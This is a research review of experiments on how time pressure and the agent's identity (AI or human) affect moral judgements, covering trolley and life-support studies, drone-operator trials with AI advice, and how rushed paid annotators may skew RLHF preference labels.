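In the self-driving-car experiments, hurried people spared pedestrians more often. This may be because a machine was driving, or they might have judged a human driver the same way. Finding out requires an experiment that varies both the agent and the pressure on the rater. Researchers have varied the agent many times, but they disagree about when people judge an AI differently from a human.

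### When an AI gets different ratings from a human

In a 2015 trolley study, Malle and colleagues had Americans judge a repairman or a repair robot at a rail switch in a mine. A runaway train would kill four miners unless the agent diverted it towards a single miner. Participants found diverting the train more permissible for the robot than for the repairman. They also blamed the repairman considerably more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost equally for both choices.

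Later experiments support the blame result better than the permissibility result. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reports three more studies in which people blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports the same pattern in Japan and the United States. In the first of its two experiments, 503 Japanese participants said whether diverting the train was permissible, learned what the agent had done, and then rated blame on a slider. About 16% of those who judged the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement, for example because it was "just a robot". The average in three earlier American studies was 32%, so the size of any difference between ratings of robots and humans may depend partly on how researchers treat such participants.

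In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) cite thirteen studies by Malle's group in which people held humans and robots to similar norms but blamed humans less than robots for inaction. In Chen and Xie's own experiment, 1,002 US adults each judged one of four versions of the mine scenario and answered two yes-or-no questions.

| What participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
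|---|---|---|
| A repairman diverting the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A robot diverting the train | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, after reading that engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers programming it to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Answers about the repairman and the robot did not reliably differ on either question. But with about 250 people in each group, the margin of error on the permissibility difference is about 8 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a 5-point gap. Standard trolley cases may also be poorly suited to detecting a difference. Chen and Xie cite Kneer and Viehoff's argument that agent effects are unlikely where most people already favour the sacrifice.

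Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by 9.2 points on permissibility (p = 0.029) and 10.4 points on what it should do (p = 0.008). Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a sacrifice in an emergency but object to turning it into a standing rule, or that they may object to handing such a decision to a machine at all. The participants' written reasons give the second explanation some support. When a language model coded these answers, the objection that robots lack moral agency was the main or secondary theme in 7.6% of those about the plain robot and 12.4% of those about the programmed one.

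The agent effect is clearer in decisions about life support. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. In the main story, Andy has been in a coma for five years and will probably never regain consciousness. A human or robot doctor decides whether to turn off his ventilator, and participants rate their approval on six items scored from 1 to 7.

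In the first experiment, with 628 people, approval of turning off the ventilator was 0.76 points higher for the human doctor (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.04). In a Czech version with 301 people, the gap was 0.52 points. There was no reliable gap in either experiment when the doctor kept the ventilator on. Three further experiments split the decision between an adviser and a decision-maker, and approval of turning it off was highest when both were human. In the largest of these, with 1,154 people, approval of turning it off was 0.63 points lower for an all-machine team than for an all-human one, but approval of keeping Andy alive was about the same.

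In Laakasuo and colleagues' fourth study, the patient was instead conscious and asking to die. Among 830 participants, approval was still higher for human doctors, by 0.43 points overall. The gap was not statistically significant when the doctor withdrew treatment (0.29 points, interval −0.11 to 0.70), and they suggest that a patient's request may remove the agent effect. This comparison is weak evidence for that, because the interval is wide and the gap did not reliably differ between types of treatment in the main analysis. They also write in the abstract that the effect disappeared for lethal injections, but their detailed results show a reliable gap for medically assisted death.

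Zhang and colleagues found that the type of dilemma matters too. In the trolley experiment described earlier, students blamed an AI program 12 points more than a railway worker, and the type of agent accounted for about 5% of the variation in blame. In a second experiment, 194 students judged the footbridge case. They rated pushing the man as more wrong than not pushing him (65 against 39 on a 100-point scale), but the type of agent made no reliable difference to any of the four ratings. Average blame was 45 for the AI and 46 for the human.

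In a third experiment, 236 students judged both dilemmas. An agent effect appeared again in the trolley case but not in the footbridge case. This time the effect was in permissibility (50 for the AI, 59 for the human), and blame did not differ reliably overall. Zhang and colleagues describe the three experiments as converging. The switch from blame to permissibility makes that less convincing, because a study with four ratings has four chances to find a difference.

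They speculate that people reason about the trolley case and so notice who is acting, while in the footbridge case their horror at the push draws their attention to the act. If this is right, hurried raters should notice the agent less, and the agent effect in the trolley case should shrink. But the two dilemmas differ in more ways than the kind of thinking they provoke, so comparing them can't replace an experiment that hurries raters.

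The remaining disagreement is about whether people have a general bias against machines. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) had 360 people evaluate crashes in which a human driver or an autonomous vehicle killed either the person inside or one, two or five pedestrians. Participants considered either choice more justifiable when a human made it. In a second experiment, giving the vehicle a name, Alina, and describing it as having a mind reduced the gap. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) found no such bias across stories about driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that followed one, and whether the agent was human or machine made no difference.

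Some of this conflict arises because studies ask different questions, and ratings of permissibility, blame and approval can differ even for a human agent. Some arises because studies describe the agent differently. Raters are judging different things when they read about a robot with no history, a robot with named programmers or a car called Alina. Laakasuo and colleagues found that doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of their effect, so the effect should be smaller when the story resolves those doubts.

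### The missing experiment

These experiments show that raters sometimes treat an AI differently from a human, but they don't show whether pressure changes that difference. Testing this requires randomly assigning raters both to an agent and to a level of time pressure or cognitive load. A brief search found no experiment that did this and reported whether the difference changed.

Walker's web survey comes close to testing this because it varied the time limit and some participants imagined driving instead of riding in a self-driving car. But the participants who imagined driving were deciding what they would do themselves rather than judging another driver.

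*Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* compared human with AI advisers and also induced cognitive conflict in participants. Participants blamed human advisers less than AI advisers and trusted them more, and conflict increased trust in the adviser. But people can feel conflicted without time pressure or cognitive load, so inducing conflict does not test the effect of either.

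*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) measured cognitive load as an outcome instead of imposing it. People facing moral dilemmas received recommendations from a human, an AI or an AI that gave reasons, and they reported similar mental effort in each case (p = 0.303). This is slight evidence that dealing with an AI doesn't in itself take more mental effort, although these participants were taking advice, not judging the adviser.

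Including distracted or inattentive raters doesn't seem to have erased the agent effect in the life-support experiments. In the Czech version, the researchers excluded people who said they couldn't answer in a quiet and concentrated manner, along with those who failed attention and other checks. The results were essentially the same when everyone who had rated the decision was included (376 people instead of 301). In the English version, including the people who failed the checks made the results stronger. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to be inattentive, and there may have been too few inattentive raters to change an average much.

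Existing studies allow only a rough, indirect comparison between AI and human agents. In Frank and colleagues' third study, hurried participants chose to save two passengers over one pedestrian about 31 percentage points less often than unhurried ones. In the human dilemmas used by Tinghög and colleagues, utilitarian answers were 3.3 points more common under time pressure than after a delay. Subtracting one change from the other would suggest that hurry lowers utilitarian responses by about 34 points more when the agent is an AI.

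The 34-point figure can't be used to estimate the agent's effect, because the two studies also differed in their materials, time limits and exclusion rules. Any of these could have produced much of it.

### A difference of differences

A single experiment with four groups avoids this problem. Everyone reads the same story, in which either an AI or a human acts, and rates it either under pressure or unhurried. The quantity needed is:

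D = (AI under pressure − AI unhurried) − (human under pressure − human unhurried)

In an invented example, raters score blame from 0 to 100. They give the AI 44 and the human 32 without pressure, and 50 and 34 under pressure. Pressure raises the AI's blame by 6 points and the human's by 2, so D is 6 − 2 = 4. D is also the change in the agent effect, which grows from 12 points to 16.

Researchers who ran only the two AI groups would find the 6-point rise but could not tell whether it had anything to do with AI. If they ran only the two groups under pressure, they would find a 16-point agent effect without knowing whether pressure had contributed to it.

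D can differ from zero for reasons unrelated to moral judgement. If pressure makes a fifth of raters click at random, so that their scores average 50, the AI's average moves from 44 to 45.2 and the human's from 32 to 35.6. The agent effect shrinks from 12 points to 9.6, so D is −2.4, although nobody has changed their view of machines. Hurried raters may also miss the word "robot" and picture a person, which would shrink the effect too. Asking raters at the end who made the decision would identify those who missed it.

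With yes-or-no questions, the scale can also determine whether pressure appears to affect ratings of the AI or the human more. Suppose that pressure lowers the share of people who call an AI's act permissible from 50% to 40%, and the share who call a human's act permissible from 90% to 84%. The effect is larger for the AI in percentage points (10 against 6), but larger for the human in odds, with an odds ratio of 0.58 (5.25 ÷ 9) against 0.67 for the AI (0.67 ÷ 1). Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, and be wary of a result that reverses when they change it.

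### Three accounts and what would count against them

Pressure could enlarge the agent effect, shrink it or leave it unchanged. The invented blame ratings below illustrate all three possibilities. Blame for the AI is the same in every row, so the possibilities can be distinguished only by how much blame the human receives.

| Account | AI, unhurried → pressed | Human, unhurried → pressed | D |
|---|---|---|---|
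| Pressure strengthens a quick aversion to machines | 44 → 50 | 32 → 32 | +6 |
| Pressure removes the effort of treating machines differently | 44 → 50 | 32 → 46 | −8 |
| Pressure affects both agents alike | 44 → 50 | 32 → 38 | 0 |

The first account builds on Bigman and Gray's (2018) finding, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that people dislike machines making life-and-death decisions. If people feel this dislike immediately and moderate it only when they stop to think, their ratings should show more of it under pressure. D should then be positive for blame and wrongness, and negative for permissibility or approval. An agent effect that stayed the same or shrank would count against this account, provided the pressure was strong enough to limit thought and raters had noticed the agent was an AI.

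Some results from studies without time pressure fit poorly with the idea that people generally dislike machines making moral decisions. Such a dislike should also have lowered approval of the robot doctor who kept Andy alive, but it did not. It should also appear in the footbridge case, where quick emotional reactions should matter most according to dual-process theory, but Zhang and colleagues found no effect of agent type there. The dislike may apply only to some decisions that lead to a death.

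On the second account, rating an AI differently takes thought, so pressure should bring ratings of the two agents closer together. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can more easily imagine themselves in a human's position than in a robot's, and so more easily justify a human's decision. If imagining this still takes some effort, hurried raters will excuse the human less and blame the human more, as in the table. Zhang and colleagues' explanation implies instead that hurried raters will stop penalising the machine, so its blame will fall towards the human's. The evidence on load and intentions also suggests a smaller agent effect for accidents.

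Chen and Xie's results suggest another possibility. An unhurried rater may wonder who programmed the robot, even when the story doesn't mention it, and so approve of the sacrifice less. A hurried rater may not have time to think about the programmer. Time pressure would then raise approval of the robot and leave approval of the repairman unchanged.

An agent effect that persisted or grew under pressure would count against the second account in all its forms. So would a reduction in the effect that disappeared once the analysis accounted for guessing and misreading. The account makes no prediction where unhurried raters already judge the agents alike, as they did on permissibility in the mine scenario. Testing it therefore requires a judgment on which unhurried raters reliably treat the agents differently, such as blame for inaction or approval of turning off life support.

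On the third account, pressure may make everyone harsher or draw every rating towards the middle of the scale, but it changes ratings of an AI and a human by the same amount. A D that reliably differed from zero in either direction would count against this account. A nonsignificant result would not support it, because a small experiment could miss a D of 6 or 8 points. Support would require a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter, which takes far more raters than a comparison of two groups.

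The second account has slightly more support than the first, but that support comes from researchers' explanations of ratings made without time pressure. The third is the simplest, and anyone who applies findings about human agents to AI already assumes it. Rehren's pooled results show that pressure has little average effect on judgements of human acts. If the third account is right, pressure should have equally little effect on judgements of AI, at least for the same questions and dilemmas.

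### The rater's speed and the AI's speed

The time a rater has to judge a decision is separate from the time the AI took to make it. For example, a rater may have five seconds to judge a decision that took the AI a minute. The AI's decision time is part of what the rater judges, and it can change a rating even when the rater has unlimited time.

*Reverence over Rapidness* (Yang) describes twelve preregistered experiments with 6,971 people. Participants appreciated an AI more when it took longer over a moral trade-off than over a non-moral one with the same structure. This held for classic dilemmas such as the trolley problem, for resource-allocation problems, and when the slower decision led to a worse outcome. The preference disappeared when the slow decision involved no moral question or no trade-off, so participants were not rewarding slowness in general.

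Yang attributes the preference mainly to people overextending an intuition about good moral decision-makers. They expect a conscientious person to hesitate before sacrificing someone, and they expect the same of a machine, even though a longer computation may not reflect that kind of hesitation. The evidence supported this explanation more than ones based on specific beliefs about the AI's mind or the quality of its decisions. Outside moral decisions, NYU's *Faster Isn't Better* reports that people rated a chatbot most useful when it responded after a nine-second delay.

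None of this shows that a slow rater approves of an AI more, or how a hurried rater would respond to a slow AI. De Neys's studies suggest that hurried raters might still give a slow AI credit for its slowness, but his participants rated human reasoners, not an AI's moral decisions.

The two speeds are easily confused in an experiment on the agent effect. Most stories leave out how long the agent took to decide. Raters may assume that a robot decided instantly and that a repairman hesitated. If so, part of the agent effect is an effect of imagined speed. Raters may also excuse a repairman who had only seconds but expect more of the robot's engineers, who had time to reflect before the emergency, as Chen and Xie point out.

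Stating the same decision time for both agents would remove that difference. To study how the AI's speed and the rater's speed each affect ratings, an experimenter could vary the AI's stated time, say half a second or forty seconds, independently of the rater's time limit. If raters watch the system produce its answer live, the countdown should start only once the answer is on the screen. Otherwise a slower AI would leave the rater less time to judge it.

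## Accepting or rejecting an AI's harmful recommendation under time pressure

Someone who supervises an AI system may have to judge its decision before it takes effect. For example, an operator may have a few seconds to accept or reject an air strike that the system recommends. Armed forces already use AI to support decisions, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the United States in its war against Iran as a case. Unlike a survey participant's rating, the operator's answer determines whether the strike goes ahead. That answer also depends on how much the operator trusts the system.

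Suppose an operator thinks a strike is justified only if it is at least 80% certain that the people on the screen are enemies. From the picture alone, the operator is 60% sure, and so would hold fire. An AI that the operator believes to be right 80% of the time then identifies them as enemies. Bayes' rule gives the operator's new level of certainty:

P(enemy, given the AI's advice) = (0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

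The operator now strikes, but would have held fire if they had believed the AI to be right only 60% of the time, because the result would have been 69%, below the 80% threshold. That threshold is the moral part of the decision, and it is the same in both cases. Time pressure could change the threshold, the operator's reading of the picture or their trust in the AI, and researchers can't tell which from a record of accepted recommendations.

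### Cadets as drone operators

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators. On each trial, they read about the enemies, allies, civilians and infrastructure near a target, and pressed a button to attack or hold fire. They had 15 seconds to decide in half the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half. If they ran out of time, the program moved on. They did the task with and without an AI's advice, which appeared after they reviewed the scenario but before they decided.

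Some trials had an obvious answer, because either enemies were present and an attack put no civilians or infrastructure at risk, or there was no good reason to attack. In the "moral" trials, an attack would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a very similar experiment. According to its supplement, the researchers wrote 128 scenarios that varied in the importance of the target, the risk to infrastructure, the likely number of civilian casualties, the risk to allied troops and the consequences of acting or not. Five expert officers judged 30 to be clear cases and 55 to be morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of those 55, and the researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would attack.

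These experts chose to attack only 20% of the time, which the supplement describes as hesitation that confirms the scenarios' difficulty. But if the 20% refers to the 15 selected scenarios, four of the five officers declined to attack in each one, which looks more like agreement. In Salatino and colleagues' experiment, participants attacked in 60% of moral trials. If they saw the same scenarios, they were much more willing to attack than the experts.

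The 20% figure also means that advice to attack in a moral trial is wrong only by the standard of the officers who would have held fire, whereas advice to attack when no enemies are present is plainly wrong. A participant who follows the advice in a moral trial may sincerely agree with the officer who would not have held fire.

### Advice, time pressure and responsibility

*Split-Second Decisions* reports an experiment in which some of the AI's recommendations were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations when the AI made them. A shorter time limit did not significantly increase this effect, and time pressure alone did not significantly change their decisions. The preprint concludes that moral decisions are more robust to such constraints than researchers had thought.

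Salatino and colleagues had also expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI. The only factor that they report as affecting attacks is the type of trial. Participants attacked in 95.8% of trials where attacking was clearly right and 1.8% of those where it was clearly wrong.

Both experiments also measured how responsible participants felt. In the conference paper, participants saw a picture of the outcome after each decision and then rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully). The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with the longer time limit and 71 with the shorter one. The drop was slightly larger in moral trials, from 74 to 70. These differences were statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. Because participants saw the outcome before rating their responsibility,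 the ratings may partly reflect whether the attack had gone well.

Salatino and colleagues go too far in saying that the lower ratings under time pressure support the idea that hurry leads to over-reliance on automated systems, because the average for hurried decisions includes those made without any AI. People may feel less responsible for a rushed decision simply because it was rushed. In the preprint, participants felt less responsible with the AI, especially under high time pressure, but they seemed to adjust how responsible they felt when the AI's advice was wrong.

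Time pressure seems to increase reliance on automation when a question has a factual answer. Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions, and caught fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that hurried people also relied more on automation when comparing faces. Moral decisions may be different, as the preprint suggests, but the drone experiments may also have been too small to show the same effect.

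### Whether the drone experiments could have detected a moderate effect

The degrees of freedom in Salatino and colleagues' statistics imply that the analysis of attacks included about 28 of the 36 participants, and the analysis of responsibility included 34. Salatino and colleagues don't explain the difference. Participants who missed deadlines may have made too few decisions to analyse. If so, the results would leave out the people whom the time limit affected most.

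Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.5 standard deviations moderate. A study in which 28 people each experience both time limits has roughly a 70% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

A rough calculation converts this into percentage points. Each participant had 15 moral trials for each combination of time limit and advice. If every decision has a 60% chance of being an attack, a participant's attack rate over 15 trials will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 15), or about 12.6 points. For 28 people and the usual 80% chance of detection:

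Effect of time pressure on attacks: about 7 points

Effect of time pressure on the AI's influence: about 14 points

The second figure is twice the first because it applies to a comparison between two differences, each based on half as many trials. If the AI's advice raised the attack rate by 10 points among unhurried participants, time pressure would have to increase that effect to about 24 points for the study to detect the change reliably. These figures assume that time pressure affects everyone equally. If it doesn't, the change would be harder to detect, though differences in how clear-cut the scenarios are would make it easier.

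The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate effect, and could very easily have missed a moderate increase in reliance on the AI. The preprint could have missed these too if its sample was similar. The preprint's comparison also depends on the wrong recommendations, which were only some of the total. The two reports may share participants, so they shouldn't count as two independent failures to find an effect.

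The four-second limit may also have been too mild. Accuracy on the clear trials was so high that, even if every mistake had happened under that limit, participants would still have got more than nine in ten right. They may have needed only a second or two if they had reviewed the scenario before the clock started or had already seen it in an earlier block. The result justifies saying "no significant increase", but it is too weak to justify "robust".

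### One to three seconds before impact

At shorter intervals, people may fail to react in time. In *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, 61 people could make a simulated automated vehicle change lanes. One, two or three seconds before impact, a group of five pedestrians appeared in either lane, and in half the scenes a single pedestrian stood in the opposite lane. Participants mostly avoided the group.

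Participants were more likely to veer into the group when they had one second left than when they had two or three. The abstract calls this a violation of utilitarian ethics under time pressure. However, in half the scenes the group was alone, and no moral theory recommends leaving an empty lane to hit five people. Participants with one second left may have seen people on the road and intervened before working out which lane those people were in.

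A small follow-up makes this explanation more plausible. Kaul (2021), in *Ethics or Self Preservation?*, replaced the pedestrians with bollards and analysed responses from 19 people, who pressed the space bar to change lanes. When five bollards were ahead, they changed lanes 96% of the time. When one bollard was ahead and five were in the other lane, they steered into the five in 89% of cases with one second left, but in only 36% with two or three seconds left. Nobody's life was at stake, so the errors at one second look like hasty reactions. Kaul found no significant effect of time overall and treats the difference as anecdotal. A larger study of 204 people by Singh, Yahoodik and colleagues (2024), *Ethical decision-making in older drivers during critical driving situations*, used the same kind of task with pedestrians and found an effect of the time available.

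*Ethical decision making behind the wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020) separated reaction from moral choice more directly, though its participants were driving the car themselves. In a simulator, fog hid five pedestrians until two seconds before impact. Sixteen drivers could avoid them only by steering into one other pedestrian, and seven did so. Another 16 had an empty lane next to them, but only ten avoided the group.

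The six participants who hit five people when the next lane was empty can't have been following a moral rule against sacrificing someone, because there was no one in that lane to sacrifice. They also agreed almost as strongly as the others that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible (4.33 against 4.38 out of 5). If slow or mistaken reactions were equally common in the first group, they would explain six of its nine failures to avoid the five people, leaving only three to be explained by moral reluctance, chance or something else.

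Driving habits can also be mistaken for moral choices. Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, tested 31 students in a simulator where a bus or a truck suddenly pulled into their lane. Students swerved right about twice as often as left. In the scenes with the least warning, 65% made the choice coded as utilitarian when that meant turning right, but 23% did when it meant turning left. A researcher who tested only one of these arrangements could have concluded that hurried drivers were mostly utilitarian or mostly not, depending on which direction was coded as utilitarian.

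The drone experiment's clear trials, like Samuel and colleagues' empty lane, show how often people make mistakes when there is no moral conflict. Participants rarely made mistakes in the clear trials, so slow reactions probably explain little of what they did in the moral trials.

### Felt effort and imposed load

Salatino and colleagues say that time pressure increases cognitive load, but they did not report a measure of that load. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) measured how much effort people felt but did not impose any cognitive load.

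Participants in Russia answered 18 moral dilemmas after hearing other answers to them. For 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers had chosen socially undesirable answers. One group heard the answers from six actors on a video call who posed as fellow participants. Two other groups heard recordings in a robotic voice that they believed was an AI, and for one of these groups the recordings included a short philosophical reason. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, the averages were 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that didn't. The paper is inconsistent about whether the AI's answers were deontological or utilitarian, so it is unclear which kind of answer the advice moved people toward.

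The groups' similar scores on a workload questionnaire can't show whether load makes people more likely to follow an AI. Even if people who felt more effort had followed the AI more, the effort might have led them to follow it, or hearing a disagreeable answer might have made the task feel harder. It might also be that people who find every task tiring tend to follow advice.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning half the participants to remember seven digits while they heard the AI's answer and gave their own. If that half agreed with the AI more often, the added cognitive load would be the likely cause. Researchers could still use the workload questionnaire to check that the digits had made the task harder.

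### What an accepted recommendation reveals

Many people who accept a recommendation would have done the same thing without it. If cadets attack in 60% of moral trials on their own and in 70% when an AI recommends attacking, the advice may have changed only one decision in ten. Those changed decisions are also hard to interpret, because the AI may have changed the cadet's moral view or just the cadet's beliefs about the facts.

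*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two drone-simulation experiments, led by Colin Holbrook, that recorded participants' beliefs about the target separately from their decision to fire. Participants first decided whether an ambiguous image showed enemies or civilians. They then heard an AI's opinion, decided whether to change their answer, and chose whether to fire a missile. The AI's opinions were random. According to UC Merced's *Study*, they swayed participants' judgement even though the researchers had warned that the advice could be wrong. Someone who changes "civilians" to "enemies" and then fires may have kept the same view of when killing is justified.

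Accepting advice can also be a way of avoiding open disagreement. In the conformity study, participants answered aloud and then on a private form. With the human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the private ones, compared with only 0.8% and 2.6% with the two versions of the AI. People seem to have felt little need to pretend to agree with a machine, so accepting an AI's recommendation may reflect private opinion better than agreeing with a group does. But participants gave the private answer straight after the spoken one, so it can't show whether they would still have endorsed the act a day later.

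The meaning of acceptance also depends on the options available. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, criticises earlier research for offering only two choices. A cadet who wanted to wait, or to ask for another look at the target, had to attack or hold fire. The cadet might accept the AI's recommendation as the less bad option and still rate it as wrong.

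A rejection is just as ambiguous, since people may distrust advice simply because an algorithm gave it. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that found strong aversion to algorithmic advice, especially when an attack risked high collateral damage. Explanations from the AI reduced this aversion. An operator who rejects an AI's recommendation to strike might therefore have accepted it from a human officer, or from an AI that explained it.

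## Paid annotators and the training of language models

When a paid annotator chooses between two answers from a language model, the choice can affect what the model tells many other people, whereas a drone operator's answer settles one strike. The evidence on annotators is direct in that they are rating AI, but most of it comes from labelling tasks that involve no moral decision.

### From a preference label to a language model

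Suppose an emergency dispatcher has one free ambulance and asks a language model where to send it. The first call was about a crash with one badly injured person, and the second was about a crash with three. Anyone who has to wait will probably die. In answer A, the model recommends sending the ambulance to the three people and gives its reasons in the last paragraph. In answer B, it recommends taking the calls in order, saying that nobody should weigh one life against others.

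An annotator who picks A creates one preference label. Developers collect labels for all kinds of prompts and use them in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, to predict the labels. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers A depends only on the gap between the two scores:

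P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. If 12 of 20 annotators choose A, the gap between the scores that fits best is the logarithm of the odds, ln(12 ÷ 8), or about 0.4.

The reward model has to fit all the pairs of answers that annotators compared, so it learns which features of an answer go with a high score. If annotators tend to prefer answers that save the most people, the reward model may give high scores to similar answers about organ transplants or evacuations, even if no annotator compared answers on those subjects.

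Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the ideal result of this step, where λ is the strength of the penalty:

odds of A over B after training = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ λ)

Suppose the original model was equally likely to give either answer, and the gap is 0.4. If λ is 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who prefer A. If λ is 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. A modest majority among annotators can therefore lead the model to give the same answer almost every time, and a modest error in their labels could grow in the same way.

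### How annotators work

*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reposts a newspaper investigation based on interviews with ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates the output of Google's AI products. One worker described reading a prompt and two responses, then choosing the one that better fitted the guidelines. Another worker's time limit per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. At 240 words a minute, reading two such responses takes about four minutes, so the shorter limit would mainly have reduced her time for checking facts and thinking.

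A third worker had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and ended up moderating only violent and sexually explicit material. She said the pressure had caused anxiety and panic attacks. Google told the newspaper that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, hurried ratings could distort a model's evaluation without changing its training.

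Time targets are common elsewhere too, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. The organisers surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They found that 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time per task, and more than half of that group thought it was often too short for accurate work. A former worker for the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired unpaid if the worker exceeded the time limit. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented, and many respondents did other kinds of data work besides comparing answers.

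Paying per item encourages people to hurry even without a timer. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan worker in Colombia who earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. To make $3 an hour, she would have to complete 12 tasks at the highest rate and 60 at the lowest.

She also works for five labelling platforms. In the US survey, 55% of respondents had at least one other job, and one evaluator said she worked while her daughter played and napped. Many annotators also have to watch for new work. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta*, a former data labeller in Kenya describes sitting at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task will arrive, but still with targets to meet. Once work arrives, sessions can be long. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* mentions an Outlier worker in India who spent about five hours a day comparing pairs of answers.

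Distressing material adds to the strain. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 62% of respondents had no mental health support from their employer, and only 1% had a limit on their time working with sensitive content. One worker described seeing videos of people dying.

These reports are good evidence that many annotators work under time pressure or with divided attention, but they don't show how this changes the labels. The annotators' time limits are also minutes long, compared with 4 to 35 seconds in most experiments on time pressure. A five-minute limit may still cut deliberation if annotators spend most of that time reading.

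### Measured effects on labels

If annotators get tired, their labelling should change as the work goes on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh. If an annotator repeats the previous label with probability q, the average run is 1 ÷ (1 − q) labels long, so the chance of repeating a label rose from roughly 31% to 44%.

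Agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs also became more common. The paper interprets the runs as a sign that annotators had begun to label automatically, which is plausible. But the increase was consistent for only two of the three annotators, and a less varied mix of texts in the later batches could also have lengthened the runs.

Annotators who speed up are not always tired. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in the same texts twice. Their average time fell from 6.56 minutes per text to 5.86, while agreement between them hardly changed. They had probably become better at the task.

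*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) checked for drift by secretly repeating 80 items. Its two annotators, who labelled items as annoying or not, gave 61 and 67 of the repeated items the same label as before. One annotator's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The share stayed flat within each batch, whereas fatigue during a session should have changed it gradually. The researchers had analysed the first batch before the second was labelled, so the annotator's standards may have changed for other reasons.

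In *SCOOTER* (2025), online annotators rated real and altered examples. Their average ratings were mostly consistent from early morning to late night, with larger deviations in one experiment. Those deviations can't be attributed to tiredness, because people who work at three in the morning may differ in other ways from those who work at noon.

What annotators have been thinking about can affect how they rate harm. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators who first recalled relevant personal experiences gave an average harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 from 44 who did not (p = 0.029). The recall group also had a longer median session (51 minutes versus 44 minutes), so recall may not fully explain the difference. What annotators have just read may also affect their ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported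 giving texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones.

Research on preference labelling is scarcer. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, tracked people's mouse movements while they read a prompt and two responses. People re-read a response in about half the trials, most often the one they later chose, but they rarely returned to the prompt. In the ambulance example, the numbers of injured people are in the prompt, so an annotator who misreads them may never notice the mistake.

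Annotators agreed with one another more when they re-read and less when they took a long time. Difficult pairs probably cause both long reading times and disagreement, so a shorter time limit wouldn't necessarily improve agreement.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) gives one of the few figures for fatigue in preference labelling. The quality score fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators chose between two answers, and by 0.03 an hour when they used sliders that let them express uncertainty. But only five annotators used each method, and Du doesn't explain what the score measured. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates annotators who grow more tired after a set number of labels, so it doesn't measure fatigue in real people.

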